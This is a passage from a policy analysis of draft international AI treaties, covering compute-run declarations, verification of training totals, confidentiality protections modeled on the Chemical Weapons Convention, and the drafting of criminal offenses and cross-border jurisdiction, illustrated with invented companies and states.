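The 30 days would barely delay a developer that filed while still preparing its data. Corrections matter because developers often change their plans, and without a tolerance every small change would need a new form.

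### Cloud providers and military sites

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can report the same run separately. The provider knows which customer used which chips and for how long, though not necessarily what the customer computed. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require such reports. The MIRI draft has no separate duty for cloud companies, but it lists workload declarations by a cluster's operator as a possible verification method.

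If a company in one member state rents chips in another, both states have jurisdiction over the run. Both should declare it, the first from the developer's records and the second from the provider's, so that the secretariat can compare the two. Scher and colleagues would not automatically bar customers in non-party states from renting chips in member states, and for those runs the provider's report would be the only one. When a developer owns its chips, officials have to rely more on sales and electricity records.

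Armed forces will ask for an exemption. The Miotti draft covers military as well as civilian systems, and the MIRI register has no exception for military chips. Scher and colleagues recognize that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, and would allow sensitive sites to have more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors or give them less access. The state would still have to declare those sites. The START I treaty of 1991 is a precedent, because under it the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons through a classified agreement.

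A full exemption for military sites would be easier to negotiate, but a state could then escape the treaty by putting its largest data center under military command. If negotiators cannot agree on full declarations, a weaker option is to have each state declare the number and type of chips at each military site and the site's region. The state would deposit the exact address and serial numbers in sealed form, to be opened if another party challenged the declaration.

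### One facility and one run

The companies and dates in this example are invented. A treaty with the MIRI draft's terms entered into force on 1 March 2029. Tarnbrook Cloud owns a facility in Arden with 1,024 H100s, and Osmund Labs rents all of it to train a language model. The tables show which entries the MIRI draft requires and which a drafter would have to add.

| Facility register | Entry | Basis |
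|---|---|---|
| Owner and operator | Tarnbrook Cloud | Added |
| Location | 14 Mill Road, Easton, Arden | MIRI draft |
| Chip type | NVIDIA H100 SXM | MIRI draft |
| Quantity | 1,024 chips in 128 servers | MIRI draft |
| Identifiers | Attached list of 1,024 serial numbers | MIRI draft |
| Network links | One network, 400 gigabits per second for each chip | MIRI draft |
| Rated capacity | 1.01 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second | Added |
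| Power drawn by chips at full load | 717 kilowatts | Added |
| Date installed | 12 March 2027 | Added |
| Broken or surplus chips | None | Added |
| Tarnbrook reports to Arden's authority | 30 May 2029 | Added |
| Arden reports to the secretariat | 29 June 2029 | MIRI draft |
| Next register due | 27 September 2029 | MIRI draft |

| Run declaration | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and license | Osmund Labs, license 2029-17 | Added |
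| Site and chips | Tarnbrook Cloud, Easton, all 1,024 chips | Added |
| Kind of run | First training of a new language model | Added |
| Code | Complete, for supervised reading at the site | MIRI draft |
| Data | 5 trillion tokens of text, on the same terms | MIRI draft |
| Model size | 20 billion parameters | Added |
| Number format | 8-bit | Added |
| Estimated total | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | MIRI draft |
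| Planned dates | 15 to 22 October 2029 | Added |
| Training techniques | All on the secretariat's permitted list | MIRI draft |
| Changes approved in advance | Restarts after hardware faults | MIRI draft |
| Earlier training of this model | None | Added |
| Further training planned | Fine-tuning with 2 × 10²² FLOP, to be declared separately | Added |
| Osmund reports to Arden's authority | 31 August 2029 | Added |
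| Arden reports to the secretariat | 15 September 2029 | Added |
| Written approval | American and Chinese inspectors, 12 October 2029 | MIRI draft |
| Actual total | 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, reported on 5 November 2029 | Added |

The added fields let officials check Osmund's estimate in two ways. Training the usual kind of language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

6 × (2 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (5 × 10¹² tokens) = 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

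They can also check the total using the chips' speed. At half their peak 8-bit speed, the 1,024 chips perform about 1.01 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and would reach that total in 6.9 days, which matches the planned dates. If Osmund had declared 10²³ FLOP for the same model and data, the mistake would have been obvious before the run began.

In November, Tarnbrook decides to move eight servers containing 64 chips in total to a site in neighboring Corvia on the 20th. Arden must notify the secretariat by 6 November, and the chips cannot leave until the secretariat approves. Arden's next register, due on 26 December, should list 960 chips at Easton, and Corvia's should list the other 64.

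### Late, missing, split and mismatched reports

If Osmund started training on 15 October and Arden reported the run on the 20th, Tarnbrook's usage records would show that the report was late. The electricity meter would support those records, because busy chips draw far more power than idle ones. It would not show what the chips were computing.

Slow answers to the secretariat's questions would do more damage. When the OPCW asks a state about an error or gap that leaves it unclear whether inspectors can visit a site, it sends a reminder if the state hasn't answered after 60 days and informs its Executive Council after 90. Running at half speed, Tarnbrook's chips could perform nearly 8 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, almost eight times the MIRI draft's limit for a single run. States need to answer questions about a run within a few days, and the secretariat should be able to order a pause if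 they don't.

Missing reports are harder to detect. The OPCW's list of common problems includes new sites that should have appeared in earlier declarations, and sites that stop reporting once they drop below the threshold. The installation date in Tarnbrook's entry helps with new sites. If the facility first appeared in the September register, the 2027 date would show that Arden had left it out in June. For sites that stop reporting, the treaty can copy the British rule and require an explicit report of no activity. It could also copy the convention's three-year rule, which NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* apply in India. Under that rule, a Schedule 2 site must declare if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to in the next, so one year below the threshold does not end its duty to declare.

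Officials can look for undeclared facilities in chipmakers' sales records. Suppose sellers had delivered 1,100 H100s to Arden and the register listed only Tarnbrook's 1,024. The other 76 could form four clusters large enough to register, or they could be in sets too small to need declaring, so the gap would justify questions but wouldn't prove a violation. Records of legal sales also omit smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

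A developer can also avoid a declaration by splitting a run into pieces below the threshold. Osmund's run would take 67 pieces of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, each occupying Tarnbrook's chips for about two and a half hours. A week of nearly identical jobs from one customer, all just under the limit, would stand out in the provider's records. If Osmund divided them among several providers, only an authority that collected all the reports and matched them by customer would notice. The field for earlier training of the same model makes this evasion riskier, because Osmund would have to lie in writing.

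Mismatched figures need more careful reading. Tarnbrook would report about 174,000 chip-hours for the completed run. If Osmund reported 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, exactly half the true figure, it probably converted its 8-bit operations into 16-bit ones, which the MIRI draft does not allow. If it reported 10²³ FLOP, the chips would have averaged about 8 percent of their peak speed, which would mean that either the run was extremely inefficient or the chips were also doing work that Osmund had not declared.

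Chips that move between countries could cause the same confusion as chemicals shipped at the end of the year. If Arden and Corvia update their registers on different days, the 64 chips might appear in both registers for several weeks, or in neither. The secretariat could use the transfer notice to explain the difference, but it would be simpler to require all parties to update their registers on the same four dates each year.

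## Protecting proprietary information in declarations

A declaration gives officials, some of whom may work for a rival state, information that a company normally guards. Under the MIRI draft, Osmund Labs, the invented developer in the previous example, would have to open all its training code and data to the secretariat's staff and hand over copies of its model on request. Companies and their governments may refuse a treaty on those terms. But if a declaration contains too little information, nobody can check whether it is accurate.

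### What a declaration can expose

The model's parameters are the most valuable item. Osmund's model has 20 billion of them. At 16 bits each, they take up 40 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. Anyone who copied them could use the model without paying for its training, and Osmund could never get the copy back.

Training code and algorithms mainly interest rival developers and the governments behind them, because few criminals could afford to use them. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a rival whose methods were a year behind could use Osmund's to get the same results with a third of the computation it needs now. Training data may contain personal records or text that Osmund had no clear right to copy, so a leak could lead to lawsuits as well as help competitors.

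A cloud provider's records also expose its other customers. Tarnbrook's logs might show that a drug company rented chips every night for a month. The chip register gives addresses, which are sensitive under the MIRI draft because Article XII lets parties sabotage, seize or attack chip clusters as a last resort to prevent superintelligence.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate declarations of who owns chips from declarations of how they are used. They consider ownership less sensitive, because knowing where chips are does not help a competitor build a model. An enemy could use the locations to pick military targets, they concede, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. A drafter can therefore ask for a fairly full chip register and be much more careful with code and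 parameters.

### Two rules for sharing the same report

The version on the If Anyone Builds It website keeps declared runs confidential unless the international body finds a violation, in which case all parties receive enough information to judge whether one occurred. The MIRI draft's secretariat shares declared runs with the United States and China. Under Article X, it also gives them everything else it receives or generates and "does not filter or withhold information."

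The website's rule keeps Osmund's secrets in one organization and treats all governments alike, but it makes every government depend on that organization's judgment. If its staff missed a banned run or gave in to pressure from a powerful state, no other government would have the figures to notice. A mistaken finding could also harm the developer, because the information sent to all parties might include its code.

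The MIRI draft's rule lets the United States and China, which both have strong intelligence services, check the secretariat's work. Much of the disadvantage falls on other countries. A French developer's declaration would go to the American and Chinese governments, but France would have no matching right to see American or Chinese declarations. It would receive "appropriate information" only after formally raising a concern and asking the Executive Council for help.

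The MIRI draft's safeguards also conflict. Inspectors may not carry data out of a training site, but the secretariat can ask for checkpoints, so the code would stay on site while the more valuable parameters left. Article XIII denies parties access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but Article X, read literally, would require the secretariat to give any checkpoint it held to the United States and China. The Director-General may also publish detailed information about reviewed models if this might reduce the chance of human extinction. Either government could veto that decision, but a veto after publication would be useless.

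Scher and colleagues wrote these rules for a halt, in which nobody may use a rival's methods to train a better model. The methods would still be valuable to a state preparing to leave the agreement. Under a licensing treaty, companies would go on competing at the frontier, so the same disclosure would cost them much more. A drafter who builds a licensing treaty on the MIRI draft should replace the sharing rule, perhaps with this clause:

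"The Secretariat shall give every Party the size, dates and site of each declared training run. Code, training data and model parameters shall remain at the site, and the Secretariat shall not disclose them to any Party. If the Secretariat finds a violation, it shall report to all Parties the facts that establish the violation."

### The chemical convention's Confidentiality Annex

The Chemical Weapons Convention already balances sharing declarations with protecting confidential information. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the organization routinely gives member states each other's declarations so they can judge compliance, but it must request only the information it needs and protect what it receives.

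Under the OPCW's rules, information is confidential if the state that supplied it designates it so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could cause damage. Confidential information is classified as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. States choose the level for their own submissions, guided by criteria in OPCW (2008). A state that receives another's declaration must protect it at the assigned level and, if asked, explain how it does so.

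The organization's staff see confidential information only if their work requires it, and each job description specifies what its holder may read. The organization must notify a state at least 30 days before an employee gains access to confidential information about that state. Where possible, staff store files in a form that does not directly identify the site. Photographs and plans that inspectors need for only one facility can be kept locked up there. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to training code.

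Staff may not disclose what they learn, even after they leave, and they sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. Inspectors may not record information they come across that is unrelated to compliance. But the annex does not stop former inspectors from working for companies in the same industry. Frontier developers can pay far more than an international organization, so an AI treaty should bar such moves for a year or two.

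During inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets irrelevant to compliance through managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits. When one state challenges another over a suspected site, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed substances. It may also let inspectors enter only a set number of rooms, which they choose at random. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way.

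Under managed access, inspectors at Tarnbrook's site might see the complete list of jobs with customers' names covered. They could then pick 20 jobs at random and have Tarnbrook show that none was undeclared training. If the drug company's simulation were among them, inspectors would need to see only enough of the program to recognize it as a simulation.

If someone alleges a breach, the Director-General investigates, disciplines staff and, in serious cases, may lift an employee's immunity from prosecution. A commission appointed by the member states considers breaches that involve both a state and the organization. Companies cannot bring cases to the commission, and the annex exempts the organization from liability for its staff's breaches. In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act (1998) partly fills this gap by letting companies sue the US government for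 harm that international inspectors cause. An AI treaty could require every party to provide a similar remedy, since a single leak might cost a developer more than the international body's annual budget.

### The record of the chemical regime

The commission appears never to have ruled on a dispute. That may mean that serious breaches were rare, or that states preferred to complain in private.

The best-known leak from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was an internal engineering assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, which contained no company secrets. It became public in 2019 and fed a dispute over whether the OPCW had suppressed dissenting views. OPCW investigators concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had violated their confidentiality duties. Secrecy agreements are a weak restraint on staff who believe their employer is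 hiding the truth. The MIRI draft voids any contract that would stop a person reporting a violation to the secretariat, and a drafter who adds the OPCW's confidentiality rules to an AI treaty should keep that exception.

Outsiders have also tried to break into the organization's network. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside its headquarters in The Hague with equipment for hacking wireless networks, and expelled them.

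The Chemical Weapons Convention's record of protecting declared data is reassuring, but those data are mostly site names, chemicals and tonnages. The record is little evidence of how well an international body would protect training code or model parameters, which foreign intelligence services would try much harder to steal.

### Checking a declaration without taking copies

Negotiators can reduce the risk further by limiting what leaves the developer's building. The simplest method is for inspectors to read code and data on site, as the MIRI draft provides, and leave without copies. A competent engineer can tell whether the code uses a banned technique, but Osmund could show inspectors one program and run another. Inspectors can also remember a clever method. They could not read all 5 trillion tokens of Osmund's training text, so they would have to rely on search software and samples.

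An access log records who opened which file and when. This narrows the list of suspects after a leak, though it cannot prevent one. Logging uses ordinary technology. The developer and the secretariat should each keep a copy of the log so that neither can alter it unnoticed.

A cryptographic commitment lets the secretariat hold a developer to its declaration without seeing the contents. Osmund would run its code and data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. Osmund would send the string to the secretariat before the run. If inspectors challenged the run months later, Osmund would show them the code and they would compute the string again. A match proves that the code is the version Osmund registered, though not that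 the chips ran it. Hashing is a mature technique, but Osmund would first need to add a secret random string to the file so that nobody could test guesses about its contents.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would extend this to everything that enters or leaves a data center. Devices on its outside cables would hash the traffic, and the auditor would receive only the hashes. The auditor would later choose some at random, and the operator would produce the matching data in a separate secured facility that tests it without showing it to the auditor. If an operator misreports a fraction *p* of its records, the chance that *k* random checks catch at least one false record is

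1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks and one false record in a thousand, the chance of finding at least one false record is 96 percent. The device is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could demonstrate it in a few months. Even if it works, it would only stop an operator from sending out the results of secret work through the monitored cables, so inspectors would still have to guard against other routes out of the building.

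To check that the declared training took place, inspectors can repeat parts of it. Osmund would save checkpoints throughout the run. Inspectors would pick segments at random, start from the checkpoint before each one, repeat the computation on chips they trust and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If Osmund divided its run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP into 1,000 segments and falsified a tenth of them, repeating 30 segments would detect the falsification with a probability of about 96 percent, by the same formula. This would take a secured facility with 64 H100s a little over three days.

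In practice, the comparison is harder because optimized training systems do not reproduce a computation bit for bit, according to *OVIG* (2026). Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance, especially when the segments are long. *OVIG* compares the gradients, the values from which training calculates each adjustment to the parameters, instead of the end results, and allows for the differences that an honest repeat on other hardware produces. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might also forge records of training it never did, which would take further tests to detect. They list facilities that both sides can physically secure among the things that still have to be built. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines hashes with selective checks of fine-tuning, but it is designed for a customer checking a cloud company. In a treaty,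 the inspector would take the customer's place.

Some chips have security features that could do part of this work. In confidential computing, a chip runs an agreed program on data that even the machine's owner cannot read, and signs the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organization that develops privacy technology. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that proving workloads to a regulator this way still needs research and development. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chip safeguards that could withstand a competent state.

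A state could also report only totals, such as operations and chip-hours. This reveals the least and needs no new technology, but the totals alone do not prove that the declaration is accurate. Adding a trusted power meter would not be enough. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work ran.

A treaty signed in the next year or two could rely on site visits, logs, hashes and totals. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programs and staff interviews, which need little preparation. Repeated training segments and secure chips should start as pilot projects, and the treaty should let the parties adopt them later without a new ratification.

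### Would declarations help spies more than safety?

The objection to declarations is that they would gather the secrets of every frontier developer in one organization, whose staff would include citizens of rival states. Governments have abused international inspections before. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on the UN teams inspecting Iraq's weapons. Theft of AI secrets could defeat the purpose of the treaty. Stolen parameters would give more people access to a dangerous model, and stolen methods might erase the roughly six-month lead that Scher and colleagues attribute to American developers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favors repeating training runs but notes that this requires access to code, which in some scenarios might be as sensitive as the location of a country's nuclear weapons.

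The risk would also differ between developers. A company that sells access to a secret model could lose its main asset by giving the secretariat a checkpoint, while a developer such as DeepSeek, which publishes its models' parameters, loses little.

Supporters of declarations can reply that spies would learn little from the basic entries, since intelligence agencies can probably find the larger data centers without them. A rival could not learn how to train a model from knowing that Osmund will train one in October. Spies already target developers' staff and networks, so a declaration should be judged by how much risk it adds. The licensing duty might even reduce the total risk if it forced companies to improve their security.

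The reply is convincing for size, dates, sites and chip counts. It is much weaker for code and parameters, because the tools for checking them confidentially are unfinished. The MIRI draft permits only listed training techniques, so inspectors need to read code. A treaty that limited only computation could do without most of that access, but inspectors would then miss a new method that made a permitted run far more powerful. Negotiators must decide whether catching such methods is worth exposing the code. Until inspectors can examine code without learning its secrets, the more defensible choice is to let the home regulator read it routinely and the international body read it on site only when it has a specific reason to doubt a declaration.

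### Who receives what

The table shows how that choice applies to a run like Osmund's. Negotiators who cannot agree on full declarations can fall back on the entry for military sites.

| Item | National authority | International body | Other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and dates of the run | Full entry, with the developer's name | Full entry, with the developer's name | Size, dates and site |
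| Chip register | Full entry, with serial numbers | Full entry, with serial numbers | Site and number of chips |
| Training code | Reads it on site | Hash; reads the code on site if it doubts the declaration | Nothing |
| Training data | Searches it on site | Hash; samples on site if it doubts the declaration | Nothing |
| Model parameters | Tests the model on site | Hash of each checkpoint, and the test results | Nothing |
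| Other customers' work | Names and chip-hours | Total chip-hours, without names | Nothing |
| Site security plans | Auditor's full report | Whether the site passed | Nothing |
| Military sites | Full entry | Region, number and type of chips; address in a sealed file | Region and number of chips |
| Finding of a violation | Full file | Full file, with code and parameters kept on site | The facts that establish it |

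## Writing the prohibition: offenses, penalties and jurisdiction

A treaty that bans some AI training must require each state to make that training a crime. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the obvious model.

### How the chemical convention reaches individuals

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars states from activities such as making, stockpiling or transferring chemical weapons. Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, requires each state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) on its territory from doing the same, and to enact penal legislation to enforce the ban. The state must also apply that legislation to its own nationals anywhere in the world. If a Belgian chemist makes sarin in a country with no law against it, he still commits a crime under Belgian law.

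Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to extend their criminal law abroad only to natural persons, so a state need not prosecute its companies for what they do in other countries. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 goes further and covers British-registered companies abroad as well as British nationals. The Act sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, while Article VII sets no minimum penalty. According to the OPCW, only 62 percent of the parties had extended their laws abroad by July 2012.

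Copying Article VII into an AI treaty would extend the ban on training above a compute threshold to private persons. If the treaty barred states from training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, each state would have to prohibit such runs by anyone on its territory. The clause would not cover licenses and declarations, because it applies to private persons only the prohibitions that bind states. A state does not need a license from itself, and states rather than companies owe declarations to the international body. Unlicensed training and false reports to the national authority therefore need separate offenses.

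The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) offers sample clauses, which it describes as illustrations rather than model provisions. An AI treaty should go further and define each offense in an annex, because the definitions depend on numbers that must be the same in every country.

### What the AI drafts require states to punish

Miotti's draft obliges states to take "appropriate measures" to enforce its bans, but does not mention crimes or penalties. Because Article II bans possession as well as development, a parliament that turned it directly into criminal law would make it a crime for a student to keep a copy of DeepSeek-V3 on a university server. The article also bans "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", and nobody could know whether that phrase covered their software until a court ruled on it.

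Articles I to VII of the MIRI draft also require states to prohibit and prevent certain activities, but set no penalty. The first duty to punish is in Article IX and covers only restricted research. Read literally, the draft requires a state to penalize an engineer who develops a more efficient training method, but lets it merely warn a company that carries out a banned training run. Scher and colleagues presumably did not intend this, and moving the penalty clause into a general article would correct it.

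Neither draft expressly covers a state's nationals abroad. The MIRI draft's ban applies to any entity within a state's "jurisdiction". Some lawyers would take that to include nationals in other countries, but a government that preferred not to prosecute could read it as covering only its territory.

### The presumption about superintelligence

Under the MIRI draft, unauthorized development above the draft's limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. This presumption is useful between governments because parties can act against a project under Article XII without first arguing about its staff's motives.

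The presumption would be hard to defend in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court reversed a homicide conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. The European Court of Human Rights has been more permissive. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), it accepted a French rule that presumed a man guilty of smuggling after he collected a trunk of cannabis at an airport, but only because the French courts had still weighed the evidence in his favor. The MIRI wording gives the accused no way to rebut the presumption.

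The law might also catch very small projects. Training above 10²² FLOP needs approval, so a group that trained a model on 16 H100s for two weeks without asking would arguably have broken the limits in Article IV. Its members would then be presumed to have wanted to build a machine able to destroy humanity.

The basic offense should be exceeding the threshold, whatever the purpose. Prosecutors would have to prove an attempt to build superintelligence only if they sought a heavier sentence for it.

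### Broad definitions and *Bond v. United States*

The United States implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention with a 1998 statute that copied the treaty's broad definition of a chemical weapon, which covers almost any harmful chemical held for a non-peaceful purpose. The Congressional Research Service (2014) recounts that Carol Anne Bond, after discovering that her husband had made another woman pregnant, repeatedly put a toxic chemical on the woman's mailbox, front door knob and car door handles. The woman suffered a minor burn, which she treated with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the New York Times reported that she was sentenced to six years in prison.

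The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against Bond, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS reads chemical weapons statute narrowly, avoiding constitutional issue* (2014) quotes the main reasons. The Court wanted "a clear indication that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes" before it would read the statute so broadly, and it thought an educated user of English would not describe Bond's crime as involving a chemical weapon. This narrow reading let the Court avoid deciding how far a treaty can extend Congress's powers.

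In a case against an AI company with data centers and customers in many states, the concern about local crime would matter less than the attention to ordinary meaning. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad. If a statute also called its main offense "developing artificial superintelligence", a judge could reason that no ordinary speaker would use those words for a company that overshot 10²⁴ FLOP by a few percent. The company would escape conviction, and the United States would still be in breach of the treaty. The statute should name the offense after the act, for example "training above the prohibition threshold", and expressly cover runs that use a single site and harm nobody.

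### Four offenses and the state of mind each requires

Suppose Larkfield, with its 20,000 H100s, plans a run of 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP, just below the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. Hardware faults force it to repeat 8 percent of the work, which brings the total to 1.026 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its chips perform the excess in about 22 minutes. A strict liability offense would make the engineers criminals for this accident, but an offense that requires intent to exceed the limit would give every defendant a reason to blame the hardware.

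A workable rule would punish people who know that a run will exceed the limit or who consciously disregard that risk. The license can also require software that stops the run at the authorized total, and anyone who switched it off would find it hard to claim that the overrun was an accident. Other acts that a treaty might criminalize need different rules.

| Act | State of mind for a criminal conviction | How an honest person could commit it | Protection to add |
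|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the prohibition threshold | Knows, or consciously disregards the risk | Repeats work after a fault | Automatic stop |
| Training without a license | Knows that the run needs one; a civil fine for carelessness | Fine-tunes a downloaded model without knowing its earlier training total | Public list of models and their totals |
| False report to the national authority | Knows that the report is false | Confuses 8-bit and 16-bit operations | 30 days to correct an error without penalty |
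| Supplying chips to an unauthorized buyer | Knows, or deliberately avoids finding out | Sells to a buyer with a forged license | Online check of license numbers |

Like the duty to announce transfers, the offense of supplying chips needs a minimum quantity. The MIRI draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware that was not designed for AI but can be repurposed for it. If a parliament attached a criminal penalty to Article VI, which requires authorization for every sale, a shop could break the law by selling one graphics card to a video game player.

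The MIRI draft's definition of a chip cluster does not mention who owns the chips, so three start-ups that each kept one eight-chip server in the same office block could fail to declare a cluster that none of them knew existed. The offense of failing to declare a cluster should apply only to chips that one person or group controls.

### Companies, directors and penalties

At $2 an hour for an H100, renting the chips for a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $560,000. A large developer could treat a fixed fine of similar size as a business expense, so the maximum fine should depend on worldwide revenue. Even then, a fine does little to deter a new company with no revenue, and its owners can close it and start another.

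Prison for individuals deals with both problems if the law identifies the right people. An engineer who maintains the cooling system should not be liable for a decision by the board. The license application could name a director who certifies each run's planned and final totals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) similarly requires executives to certify American financial reports, and an executive who willfully certifies a false one faces up to 20 years in prison.

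Some legal systems do not allow companies to be convicted of crimes. Germany, for example, imposes administrative fines instead. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention (1997) lets such countries use non-criminal penalties, provided they are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and an AI treaty could do the same.

The MIRI draft calls for penalties that are proportionate and strong enough to deter. Scher and colleagues expect that penalties may need to be severe, and cite the prison terms that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set for disclosing nuclear secrets. They also suggest that governments explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. That would involve the International Criminal Court, but neither the United States nor China is a member.

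Extradition is a practical reason for the treaty to set a minimum length for the maximum sentence. Many extradition treaties cover only conduct that both countries can punish with at least a year in prison. If Corvia punished illegal training only with a fine, a director who fled there from Arden could avoid extradition.

### Research and publication

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or undermine verification. This includes work on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of spreading training over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, is not restricted. The secretariat's Research Controls division sorts the restricted work into "controlled" research, which states must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must ban. States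 may not assist prohibited research, which includes teaching it or publishing it.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and that about a million work for the most relevant hardware companies. Most of these people could not tell from words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" whether their next project was a crime. The division has to answer researchers' questions about the boundary, and national law could make its written answer a complete defense. Because the division can also move the boundary, each change should apply only to work that begins after it publishes the new rule.

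A ban on publishing would face a harder test in court. Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear law, under which information about weapon design is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Encryption is a closer parallel because the government was also trying to control software. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that export rules on encryption source code violated freedom of speech, but the court withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place.

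A first treaty would do better to punish the use of a forbidden method in a training run above the monitoring threshold, and to restrict research through the conditions on public grants, than to punish publication. A ban on publication would also silence researchers who wanted to warn others about a dangerous method, and it would probably hide some of the work from inspectors. Without a ban, however, methods would still spread, and nobody can recall a method once it is public, so governments would have to lower the thresholds faster.

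Researchers can also discover a forbidden method by accident. Article IX requires states to set up secure channels for reporting such discoveries, but it does not protect people who use them from punishment, and national law should. The same article allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers. If a statute made answers compulsory, prosecutors might not be able to use them. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair because prosecutors had relied on answers the defendant was legally required to give government inspectors.

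### Protection for people who report violations

Article X of the MIRI draft protects employees, contractors, officials and their families from dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation, and offers them asylum. Miotti's draft provides only for "appropriate protections".

The people who worked on a secret training run usually know the most about it. Article X forbids criminal proceedings as retaliation but leaves open whether the state may prosecute informants for their part in the run. Competition authorities have tested one solution, in which the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess usually escapes the fine. Immunity for the first insider to report a banned run would give every participant a reason to report it before the others do.

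Article X also protects reports to any party, so an American engineer could hand evidence about an American company to the Chinese government. Washington would call that espionage. Protecting only reports to the national authority and the secretariat would be easier to accept, but an engineer who distrusted her own government could then report only to the secretariat. Scher and colleagues mention paying informants, but warn that this may look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

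Article VIII of Miotti's draft also requires developers to share evidence of suspected violations, which on its face includes their own. This could conflict with criminal law in the many countries where people can refuse to incriminate themselves, so a prosecutor there could lose a case that began with a compulsory report.

### One run in three countries

Larkfield has its head office in Arden and subsidiaries in Arden, Corvia and Maren, three invented states that are parties to a treaty banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It trains one model simultaneously at a site in each state, exchanging updates over the internet. Each site performs 6 × 10²³ FLOP, for a total of 1.8 × 10²⁴. Dana Voss, a citizen of Arden, manages the site in Maren and knows the plan. The manager in Corvia believes that his site is training a separate model. The table shows whom each state could prosecute if all three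 used the same wording.

| Wording of the offense | Arden | Corvia | Maren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performing more than 10²⁴ FLOP of training in this country | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Knowingly taking part, in this country, in a run that exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP at all sites together | Larkfield, its directors and the Arden subsidiary | The subsidiary, if its directors knew; not the manager | The subsidiary and Voss |
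| The same, with reach to nationals abroad | Also Voss | No change | No change |
| The same, with reach to home companies abroad and the foreign companies they control | Also the subsidiaries in Corvia and Maren | No change | No change |

The first wording fails completely, although each state could believe that it had banned large runs. Jurisdiction over conduct abroad matters when another state does not act. If Maren had never passed its law, Arden could prosecute Voss only under the third or fourth wording. If Larkfield had also moved all its chips abroad and its directors had approved the run at a meeting in Maren, the third wording, which follows the chemical convention, would still let Arden prosecute any directors who were Arden citizens. Only the fourth would let it prosecute the company.

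Scher and colleagues anticipate a similar case, in which a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Article VIII handles it by listing separate acts, such as funding, hosting and supervising, so that each state must ban the part that happens on its territory. The list covers only research, but a drafter could use the same method for training:

"Each Party shall make it a criminal offense knowingly to order, finance, host or carry out any part of a training run whose total computation, across all sites and countries, exceeds the prohibition threshold. The offense shall apply to acts on the Party's territory, and to acts anywhere by its nationals, by companies organized under its law and by companies that they control."

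Governments often resent foreign laws that reach companies on their soil. In the 1990s Canada and the European Union passed measures to block American sanctions on trade with Cuba, partly for this reason. Parties to the treaty would have weaker grounds to object to each other's laws, because they would have consented to this reach in advance, but the objection would remain for states outside the treaty.

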